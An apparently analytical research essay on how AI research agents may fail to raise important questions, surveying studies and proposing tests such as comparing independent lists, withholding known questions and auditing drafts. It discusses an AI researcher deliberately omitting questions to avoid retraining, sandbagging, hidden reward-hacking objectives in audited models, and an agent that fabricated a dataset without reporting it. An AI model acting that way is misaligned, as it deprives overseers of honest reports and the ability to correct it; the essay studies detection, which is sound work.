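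Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, success is measured by a clear metric, such as a model's sycophancy score. In empirical alignment research, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual alignment research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much when the work has to be judged, so people can only think and argue about it. This research includes critiques of safety methods that nobody can test yet, and threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could come to do harm. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science and a fairly weak one in philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist.

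His main concern is whether people could judge an AI's conceptual work, not whether the AI would propose it. But a developer who can't judge such work can't easily train a model to do it well. A program can automatically reward a model for raising a score, but not for producing a good threat model. Training would therefore probably make the model much better at improving scores than at noticing dangers nobody has measured. Because proposing a new threat model is one way of raising a question, the AI would leave some questions unraised.

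Suppose a company asks an AI researcher to propose 20 projects. One candidate, "Halve the model's sycophancy score," has a benchmark and a clear end point. Another, "Find out whether our honesty tests measure honesty," has neither. If the researcher ranks projects by their chance of clear success, it will put the sycophancy project near the top and may leave the honesty project off the list.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, provide some evidence that AI systems change methods more readily than questions. They gave five language models sets of five related papers and asked for novel research ideas. The models worked within five frameworks, most of which let them search for more papers and revise their ideas. This produced 219,655 usable ideas in 12 fields. Another language model then separated the question in each idea from its methods and compared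 both with the five papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the papers, while 90.4% contained a new method.

In engineering and the natural sciences, the ideas almost always addressed an existing question. New questions were more common in sociology and business. Tang and Yang point out that new social and business developments often prompt questions in these fields. We would expect the overall pattern if models preferred measurable questions, because a new method for an old question can use the old question's benchmark. But giving a model five papers on one topic also encourages it to stay with that topic, and the main article doesn't give the corresponding shares for human papers. Nearly all the ideas came from small open models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accounted for about 1% of the runs.

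Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, tested whether an AI researcher would make the same choices as people. For each of 152 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they gave Claude Code a general direction and the earlier work the paper cited. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model because its training data ended before the papers appeared. They then checked Claude's ideas against a list of points from the human paper. The best idea for each paper fully matched 42% of the points about the research problem, but only 16% of those about the gap in existing knowledge the paper tried to fill.

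When given the human idea and asked to design experiments, the system often fell back on commonly used models and standard metrics, which fits a preference for familiar measurements. The matching scores are harder to interpret, because another human team with the same references might also have written a different paper, and an idea that matches nothing in the original could still be good.

There is also evidence from scientists who use AI as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. The study used a language model to place papers on a kind of map where similar papers lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this map than samples of other papers. The difference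 appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were concentrated where data was plentiful. A topic's original impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI work it attracted. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good personal reasons to choose such topics. This is fairly good evidence that a tool can draw research toward questions it can handle. But the study measures topics rather than individual questions, people chose those topics, and most of the papers used machine-learning methods that predate large language models.

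Other studies of AI in science are less pessimistic. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, though the result depended on how scientists used AI. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, since each paper can be unusual while the papers as a group cover fewer topics. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that AI could widen the agenda by helping scientists work with literature, code and methods from outside their own field.

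*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) used terminology to compare the topics of papers from before and after 2022. Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics, but its existing decline in the health and life sciences became much steeper. Computer science papers also grew more alike, which the study attributes to the field's focus on areas such as deep learning. Much of the similarity between papers came from their format rather than their topics, so text-based measures can overstate how much their subject matter overlaps.

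Carlsmith gives several reasons to think AI systems could do conceptual work. He considers current ones better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. Some conceptual questions also become testable, as happened with deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. AI systems could also run many experiments on methods for evaluating research, including conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI researchers as good as top human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he thinks conceptual work would still help decide which empirical projects to prioritize, so even a purely experimental programme would need someone to do it.

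### The same blind spots in many copies

Two people may overlook the same question for different reasons, but copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers adjusted in training that largely determine how the model responds. The copies' answers still differ because the software picks each word partly at random, though the same kinds of answer are likely from every copy.

Suppose a model would include a certain question in one research plan out of 1,000. If 150 copies each write a plan, there is an 86% chance that none includes it. With 5,000 copies the chance falls below 1%, but somebody then has to find the question among 5,000 plans. If the model would never include the question, extra copies don't help.

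Using several different models may help less than expected, because they may share training data. Bowkis and colleagues note that systems trained against the same reward model (a program that grades answers during training) also inherit its biases.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are. They gave each of many models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 replies to each. They scored the similarity of replies on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word. The scores combine wording and content, and the requests were everyday ones, not requests for research questions.

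In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that replies to one request will always look fairly similar, since they share a subject and a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the effect. Neither figure shows whether models repeat themselves more than people do, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

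In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, but the replies contained 37 different comparisons. Of these, 26 appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. If the same is true of research questions, asking for a long list will bring up some that a request for the single best question would miss. The evidence for this is limited, since five of the 15 models produced most of the replies with several metaphors.

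*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets from earlier studies to compare ideas from people and AI systems, such as business ideas and new uses for an object. In all five, the AI ideas were more alike than the human ones, by amounts that ranged from small to very large. However, the systems were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, and business ideas are different from research questions.

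Tang and Yang measured the range of research ideas more directly. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed only part of the gap. AI ideas were less spread out than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. These distances reflect both questions and methods, so ideas that address one question with many methods could look varied.

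The way models build ideas may explain part of the gap. Si, Chu and colleagues read 20 of the AI ideas in their study and judged that 17 mainly combined elements of the papers the system had received, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. They then had GPT-6 Astra classify the full set, and it found the same pattern in 78.4% of the AI ideas. An idea that blends several existing papers will tend to lie between them on Tang and Yang's measure, and many such blends will lie close together. A question that none of the papers suggests is unlikely to come up this way.

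Training can widen the range of research ideas a model proposes. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to explore less familiar directions before settling on an idea. Its coverage of seven broad types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 is full coverage. When the researchers removed random changes of direction early in the process, coverage fell by about 0.1. This suggests that narrowness comes partly from how developers train models. But even a model that proposes every type of research can miss a particular question.

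The size of the problem also depends on whom the AI researcher replaces. The human papers in Tang and Yang's comparison came from whole research communities, but a company's safety team might have only a dozen people who all read the same papers. Such a team has shared blind spots of its own, and an AI researcher whose range is 7.5% narrower than an entire field's could still have a wider range than the team. However, the team's blind spots probably differ from those of a competitor's staff, whereas two companies using the same AI model would both be likely to miss the same question.

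### Leaving a question out on purpose

An AI researcher can deliberately omit a question without saying anything false, so fact-checking its report would not expose the omission. An investigator would need evidence that the AI researcher had thought of the question and had a reason not to raise it.

To omit a question deliberately, an AI researcher would have to recognize that the question matters, expect the answer to change what the principal does, and want to prevent that change, for example because the company might retrain it. It would also have to want this enough to disregard an instruction to report gaps. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI system might intentionally withhold research it could have done. Such a system could also distort the evidence from tests of whether people should trust it. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2025 Anthropic research on AI researchers that subtly underperform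 on purpose, but demonstrating this ability doesn't establish that they are inclined to use it.

Deliberately leaving a question unraised is harder when many instances of an AI researcher work separately. If 50 of them had thought of the question and each had an independent 5% chance of mentioning it, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Copies of one model may make the same choice in similar situations, so the real chance could be much higher. Any of the human researchers might also think of the question, so the AI researcher could be confident that it would stay unraised only if it knew that the staff would miss it too.

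Approval training makes deliberate omission harder to recognize. In the earlier example of the one-day rule, the company had more reason to suspect that the AI researcher was leaving out questions deliberately if only those with unwelcome answers were missing. But a model that has learned to please its graders could leave out the same questions without trying to hide anything. Stronger evidence would be a missing question that the reviewers would have welcomed, but whose answer might have led the company to retrain or replace the AI researcher.

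## Can comparing independent lists of questions show what is missing?

Somebody else may have thought of a missing question that rereading an AI researcher's plan won't reveal. The simplest test is to have other people or models list the questions that bear on a decision before they see the AI researcher's list, and then study the questions that only one side raised. These lists provide a baseline, much as Crenson used East Chicago as a baseline when he studied Gary. Under strong assumptions, the overlap between lists also gives an estimate of how many questions nobody listed.

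### Making and comparing the lists

Suppose the company that is about to release a model wants to check its AI researcher's plan for testing the model. The company describes the decision to everyone in the same words and says how detailed a question should be. Each person writes a list of questions alone and hands it in before any discussion. Anonymous lists are better, because an engineer who doubts the tests may be as reluctant to speak up as Springdale's school administrators were.

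Nobody should see the AI researcher's list before writing their own, since people who have read a plan tend to comment on what it contains. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) took this precaution when it compared models with medical experts, who knew about the comparison but could not see the models' answers while writing their own. The company should also save the AI researcher's list before the AI researcher sees any others. Otherwise it could add the missing questions without the company knowing that it had left them out.

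Somebody then has to decide which questions are the same. Research on peer review offers a workable rule. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews of scientific papers into single criticisms and compared them by target, criticism and evidence. They treated two items as similar only if both the target and the criticism matched. If one reviewer wants error bars on Figure 2 and another wants different colours, they share a target but make different criticisms. By the same rule, "Does the model recognize our refusal tests?" and "Do our refusal tests cover enough crimes?" are different questions about the same tests.

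A language model can do the matching, but even with low error rates, false matches can outnumber true ones. The model that Kim and colleagues used recognized 87.1% of true matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of the other pairs. Lists of 40 and 30 questions contain 1,200 possible pairs. If 20 of them really match, a model with these error rates would produce about 55 matches, 38 of them false. Kim and colleagues used a standard statistical correction, which would bring the count here back to about 20. But the correction doesn't identify which matches are false, and each false match could hide a missing question, so a person should check every match.

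The company also has to decide which of the unmatched questions matter, and experts often disagree about this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists who rated the same criticisms agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Asking a model to decide may be worse. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts compared research questions based on human papers with questions written by a model, and agreed 54% of the time about which was less obvious. Experts and model judges agreed only 30% to 40% of the time. The experts preferred the questions based on human papers, while the model judges preferred the generated ones.

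An AI researcher should therefore not judge the importance of questions it left out. The principal can judge their importance, and should record the reason for dropping any question so that dropping it becomes a decision others can dispute.

### Estimating what nobody listed

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see all at once. The Danish marine biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used marked fish to estimate the size of a plaice population, and Frederick Lincoln described the method again in 1930. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later catches a second group. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second group, the second group probably contains about half of the whole population. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula also works for lists:

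N = (first list × second list) / overlap

Suppose the staff list 40 questions and the AI researcher lists 30, with 20 in common. The AI researcher found half of the questions on the staff's list. If its 30 questions are also half of all the questions, the estimated total is 60. The two lists together contain 50 different questions, so about 10 are missing from both.

Suppose instead that two copies of one model write the lists. They again list 40 and 30 questions, but 27 are the same. The formula gives a total of about 44, and the two lists contain 43 different questions, so coverage looks almost complete. But if 60 questions exist, 17 are missing, more than before. The estimate is too low because the copies tend to list the same questions, and the formula gives a lower total when the lists overlap more.

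When people deliberately look for different things, the estimate has the opposite error and is too high. Suppose there are only 60 questions to find. An enthusiast for the release lists 40 of them and a critic lists 30, with 10 in common. Together they have found all 60, but the formula estimates that another 60 are missing.

| Who writes the lists of 40 and 30 | Overlap | Estimated total | Questions found | Estimated missing | Really missing, if 60 exist |
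|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent authors | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Two copies of one model | 27 | 44 | 43 | 1 | 17 |
| An enthusiast and a critic | 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving a range instead of a single number. By a common approximation, the 95% interval is about 50 to 70 questions for the independent authors, but only about 43 to 47 for the two copies. The interval allows for chance variation in the overlap but assumes that the lists are independent, so the misleading estimate from the two copies looks more precise.

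The estimate from two copies still suggests how many questions that model would eventually list if the company kept asking. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies related estimators to the brands and websites that language models mention when asked the same questions many times. A company could use such an estimate to decide when to stop asking one model for more questions, but not to decide whether its research plan is complete.

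### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a question's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Lists from copies of the same model violate this assumption, as do lists from colleagues who have read the same papers or discussed the release with each other.

The formula also assumes that every question is equally likely to appear on a given list. Research questions aren't, since some are obvious and others are obscure, and this makes the estimate too low even when the people writing the lists have never met. Suppose 30 of the 60 questions are obvious and 30 are obscure. Two people working separately each list any obvious question with probability 0.9 and any obscure one with probability 0.1. On average, each list will contain 30 questions and the lists will share about 25. The formula then gives a total of about 37,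 only one or two more than the two people have found, when about 25 questions are missing, nearly all of them obscure.

The final assumption is that the set of questions is fixed. Software inspectors who read the same document face the same defects, but nobody has a complete set of research questions to check a list against. The total also depends on how finely people divide their questions. If everyone split each question in two, the estimated total would double, but the proportion missing would stay the same. The proportion is therefore more informative than the number missing.

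The matching rule can change even the proportion. Kim and colleagues found that when one human reviewer made a criticism, another human's review criticized the same target 43.8% of the time, but made the same criticism of it only 25.8% of the time. Under the formula's assumptions, a reviewer would seem to find almost half of everything by the looser rule and about a quarter by the stricter one.

### Evidence from software inspection

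Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial errors in a program and counting how many the testers found. Basin later used a second tester instead of planted errors. Eick and colleagues then applied the method to inspections. They had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This was weak evidence, because an inspector who overlooks a type of defect will also leave it out of an intuitive guess.

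Briand and colleagues ran a better test on data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had separately inspected specifications whose defects were known. One, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 defects. Others described real software for satellite ground support, and NASA had discovered their defects during later development. For each document, they made estimates from every possible combination of inspectors and compared them with the known totals.

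The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use, and the best method for three inspectors still had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, methods that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others had typical errors of 5% to 16%. Some methods with small typical errors occasionally produced extreme overestimates. Briand and colleagues considered underestimation the greater danger because it can lead a team to stop inspecting too soon.

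In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attributed underestimation to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet. They proposed grouping the defects before estimating, for example by separating defects found by only one inspector from the rest. Briand and colleagues note that they tested this on a document with spelling and grammatical errors, not on a software specification.

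These results support using at least four lists and a method that allows for obscure questions. But conditions at NASA were more favourable than they would be in a research programme. The inspectors all worked from the same fixed document, and later development had exposed many of the defects. The known total excluded any defect that nobody ever found, so even this test could not measure how badly the estimates missed such defects.

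### Lists by people and by different models

A study of peer review provides evidence about whether models from different companies produce independent lists. Kim and colleagues compared human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Among all possible pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers, 3.4% matched, compared with 20.9% for two models.

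We can put these rates into the formula because, if each criticism matches at most one other, the share of pairs that match is the overlap divided by the product of the two list lengths, which is 1/N. The human reviews then imply about 29 possible criticisms per paper, and the AI reviews about five. Five can't be right, because the average human review alone contained almost nine criticisms, and all three models together matched only 46.3% of those that humans raised. This is the same error as in the example with two copies, even though these models come from three different companies. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, and it probably exaggerates the contrast, since each model could list at most five criticisms and would tend to choose the most prominent ones.

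Comparing a model with a person is more promising. One model matched 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did. Humans had not raised 26.0% of the models' criticisms, and experts judged 81.8% of these correct. These new criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those humans had also raised. So a model can find real problems that a human panel misses, though even three models can miss many that the panel finds.

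The overlap can also be too small to use. *PRISM* (2026) describes a paper in which four human reviewers found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. The formula would have estimated 196 flaws in total if the lists had shared one flaw, and 98 if they had shared two. With no overlap, it gives no estimate. The comparison was still useful, because five of the flaws the AI found concerned the work's applicability and limitations, which the human reviewers had largely neglected.

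*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing lists of research questions. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models using only literature from before 2026, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in these papers only 18% as well as the papers covered one another's. Making the group of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. However, the models did better on the problem and the motivation than on the approach and research plan, so the overall score may understate how well they would list questions.

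Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Zhong and colleagues concluded that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. So a question that appears on only one list is not necessarily a discovery. But experts may undervalue a question for the same reason their field has neglected it, so a low rating alone is not enough to dismiss it.

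### Making the lists more independent

The peer-review results suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough. Training on other models' output may also make models more alike. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training on AI-written reviews reduced the variety among a model's reviews of the same paper. The experiments covered only one family of models, and the measure of variety may partly reflect writing style.

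Changing how a system works can make its reviews more diverse. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. Its own system, which can follow different paths through the literature on each run, scored 0.31. A company could go further by giving each model different background reading, such as accident reports for one and user complaints for another.

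People's lists are independent of a model's only if the people don't use the model to write them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much the criticisms in different reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and the number of new problems a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than others. The overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps partly because the detector missed some use of AI. A company that asks ten employees for lists could therefore receive ten versions of one chatbot's answer.

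People from other disciplines can help because they are trained to notice different problems. A machine-learning researcher may ask whether a refusal benchmark is large enough, while a criminologist may ask whether real offenders phrase requests the way the benchmark does. A nurse might notice that every test conversation involves a calm user. Outsiders will also raise questions that specialists answered years ago, so someone has to sort through their questions.

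People with opposed interests have different reasons to look for missing questions. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date has little reason to look for questions that take a long time to answer, whereas the staff who will handle complaints afterwards have a strong reason to do so. A consumer group or an insurer might look even harder. But a company that chooses its own critics can exclude the most troublesome ones, so it would be better for an outside body to choose at least some of them.

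These measures make it more likely that someone will raise a missing question, but they can make the formula less accurate. A critic who deliberately avoids the topics that everybody else covers will reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate, as in the table's last row. For a company preparing a release, finding the questions is more important than estimating their number, so it should choose people who differ as much as possible and treat the estimate as a rough guide.

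### Questions that everyone misses

Comparing lists can reveal any question that at least one person or model thought of and was willing to write down. It works whether the AI researcher overlooked the question, ranked it too low or deliberately omitted it, but it can't show which of these happened. It can also reveal questions that the AI researcher raised and the staff missed.

Comparing lists cannot reveal questions that nobody could have listed. Suppose that, besides the 60 questions in the first example, there are 20 more that neither the staff nor the AI researcher could have thought of. The lists still contain 40 and 30 questions with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. The formula extrapolates from questions that appear on one list but not the other, and these 20 appear on neither. More lists would help only if some of the people writing them could think of the missing questions.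 If they all learned about AI safety from the same literature, even a hundred lists might agree closely and all omit the same question.

A small overlap between the lists is more informative than a large one. If careful people keep raising important questions that the AI researcher's list lacks, the company has good reason to distrust the plan. If the lists largely agree, the plan may be nearly complete, or the people and the AI researcher may share a blind spot, and the company cannot tell which from the overlap alone.

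## Can an AI researcher be tested for what it leaves out?

Besides comparing lists, a principal can test the AI researcher itself by giving it a task whose important questions the principal already knows, reading the records of its work, or asking it what it left out.

### Withholding a known question

The simplest test is to leave an important question out of the briefing and see whether the AI researcher raises it. Suppose a company discovered last year that one of its models grew less careful about safety over several hours of conversation, but never published the finding. The company now asks an AI researcher to plan tests for a similar model, without mentioning the discovery. The AI researcher passes if its plan includes a test for the same problem. A published discovery would be a poorer test, because the AI researcher might remember it from training. The company should also limit the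 length of the plan, since a list of several hundred tests might include the right one by luck.

Suppose the company repeats the test with 20 different questions and the AI researcher raises 14 of them, or 70%. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. Even a perfect score would be consistent with missing one such question in six.

More questions would narrow the interval, but the company can withhold only questions that somebody has already thought of. Suppose 15 of the 20 are obvious and five are obscure, and the AI researcher raises an obvious question 90% of the time and an obscure one 10% of the time. It will raise 14 of the 20 on average. Questions that nobody has thought of are probably more like the obscure ones, so its success rate on them could be 10% or lower.

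A high score is therefore a reason to believe that the AI researcher will raise questions similar to the withheld ones when it works under similar conditions. The test can reveal a bias from training if some of the withheld questions have no benchmark. It can also reveal a blind spot that many AI models share, but not if the company's staff share it too, because they wouldn't think of the question to withhold.

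To look for deliberate omission, the company could include questions whose answers might lead it to retrain or replace the AI researcher, along with equally difficult questions that carry no such risk, and compare how often the AI researcher raises each kind. If it raised nine of ten harmless questions and five of ten threatening ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 40 questions of each kind and the same percentages, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The omissions still might not be deliberate, because training on approval could produce the same gap if graders had disliked unwelcome questions.

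When the AI researcher misses a question, the company might show it the question and ask whether it matters. A yes would be little evidence that the AI was hiding anything. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the whole list. In one experiment, models were given 15 words and a rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". On a scale where 1 is perfect, four Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed all the words that fit.

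When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reason before answering, the gap almost disappeared, apparently because they could apply the rule to each word in turn. When the models had to write software tests, where they had no simple rule to apply, reasoning narrowed the gap for Opus but didn't help GPT-5.1. No simple rule generates the questions that matter to a release decision either, so an AI researcher may fail to raise a question whose importance it would recognize at once if someone else raised it.

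### Questions that later research raised

Finished research also supplies questions that turned out to matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training cutoff. They also suggest giving a system the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project, and comparing how well the system and people can continue the work.

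Both proposals concern research in general, but a company could adapt them to test which questions an AI researcher raises. It would give the AI researcher the literature up to a certain date, describe a decision that people faced at the time, and ask which questions they needed to answer first. It could then check whether the list included a question that later research showed to be important. If the company had a full project record, it could cut the record off just before the meeting where someone raised that question.

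Two benchmarks do something similar for research directions and ideas. For *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 tasks about AI research and hid the papers that appeared after a cutoff date. In 125 of the tasks, a system has to name the main bottleneck in a field and say what removing it would make possible. Overall, research agents matched later developments only modestly better than plain language models did, and they sometimes cited the right evidence but picked the wrong problem. To keep the tasks fair, Tian and colleagues used only developments that earlier papers had given some sign of. That excludes the questions a principal is most likely to miss, which are those that took a field by surprise.

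Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for five research ideas at a time and looked for matching papers from the following months. When the models were given a summary of recent research, at least one of the five ideas matched a paper 95% of the time for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, against 76% for GPT-4.1. But the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader, and a broad idea can match many papers. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference this explained. A test for questions an AI researcher leaves out would need a strict matching rule, because under a loose one, a question as broad as "Is the model safe in unusual situations?" would count as anticipating almost any discovery.

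Later papers are also an imperfect guide to which questions mattered. A system scored against them gets full credit for predicting a fashion but none for raising an important question that researchers still haven't taken up. The company should therefore choose cases in which researchers took up a question late and the answer overturned earlier results. An AI researcher that does well on these cases can sometimes notice a question that human experts overlooked at the time. Its success doesn't show that it can find questions that everyone still overlooks. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate omission, because the answers to old questions no longer threaten the AI researcher.

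The newest models are the hardest to test this way, because researchers have finished little work since the models' training cutoffs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker models with earlier cutoffs offer more test cases, but a company needs to know about the model it uses.

### Searching for a planted problem

A principal can create a problem, rather than look for a known one, by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model trained to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. Four teams of people investigated the model with auditing tools, without being told its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So an open-ended search can succeed even when nobody has named the problem, though four teams are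 too few to show how often. The result also depends on access. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can repeat the exercise. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Their training made them less likely to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the investigator had only a chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

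Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it was hard to think of the right hypothesis, though easy to check one. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

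Ready-made material could also narrow the investigator's search. When it had access to conversations that the testing program Petri had already held with the model, its success rate fell to 30.9%. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of them it used its questions to follow up Petri's ideas. A principal who gives an AI researcher a standard list of risks may narrow its search in the same way.

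The AI investigator had the advantage of knowing there was something to find. To test an AI researcher more realistically, a company could include a model with a planted problem among several ordinary ones and ask for a routine safety review of each. If the AI researcher reported the problem, that would justify some confidence that it looks beyond the usual tests. If it didn't, it might be biased toward standard benchmarks, or it might have noticed the problem and kept quiet. The test wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the AI researcher shares with the company, because the company can only plant problems it has thought of.

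*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blinded test of the people who review AI research. Organizers would give safety researchers faulty results, or a faulty model, and see whether they caught the flaws. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch complex ones easily. The author thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar test might. The proposal tests for errors, since a planted flaw is something a reviewer can point to. To test for omissions, organizers would delete an important question from a good research plan and see whether anyone noticed.

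AI reviewers would probably do worse on that version. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models that checked lists of answers caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. People may not share this weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing medical notes caught omissions about as often as errors. But physicians know roughly what a medical note should contain, and it is harder to know what a research plan should contain.

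### Records of dropped questions

A finished plan doesn't show which questions its author considered and rejected. When the author is an AI researcher, the principal can keep its drafts, written reasoning, discarded hypotheses and abandoned runs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing such material at least temporarily, so that reviewers can look for incompetent or fraudulent behaviour.

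An AI researcher's drafts and notes support Bachrach and Baratz's claim that latent issues are observable. In Springdale, the minutes of town meetings didn't include the school administrators' grievances. But if an AI researcher asks in a draft whether a model recognizes tests, with a note beside the question that finding out would take too long, the record contains both the latent issue and a reason for dropping it. The company can then use the draft as a baseline and the note as evidence of a possible mechanism, without needing a theory about what the AI researcher would otherwise have asked.

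In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. In one run, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the data it was given. In another, it made up a dataset to save time. Neither paper mentioned this. A language model that looked for flaws in the systems' research was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

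Some biases appear only across many runs. Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory 1,000 times to choose four of 20 datasets, listed in a random order each time. In 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose about equally from all levels of difficulty, but when the list included the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest datasets rose from 18.0% to 47.1% of its choices. Small details of the briefing affected what the systems would study, though nobody intended this. A principal can look for such biases by changing one detail and repeating the task, even without access to the system's reasoning.

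Records also let the company count dropped questions. Suppose about half of all draft questions usually make it into the final research plan, but the question about recognizing tests appears in the drafts of 12 plans and in none of the final versions. If each appearance had an even chance of being kept, all 12 would be dropped only about once in 4,000 times. The company could then check whether the dropped questions are mostly slow to answer, as they would be under the one-day rule, or mostly ones with unwelcome answers.

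If most of the questions an AI researcher leaves out have unwelcome answers, its written reasoning might show whether it was hiding those answers or trying to please its graders. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning, but warn that methods for catching misbehaviour in these models may not work on more capable ones.

Someone must also be able to follow a question through the saved files. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a research system that records revisions to a design and links claims to sources, code and experiments. They found unresolved mismatches in between 3.6% and 16.7% of the links they checked, a lower share than in three other systems. Checks like these start from a claim, so they would miss a question that never led to one. To catch such questions,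 the company would have to start from each question in the drafts and record its answer or the decision to drop it.

If complete records contain no dropped questions, the company can conclude only that the AI researcher did not write any down. The records would look the same if a shared blind spot had kept a question from ever coming up.

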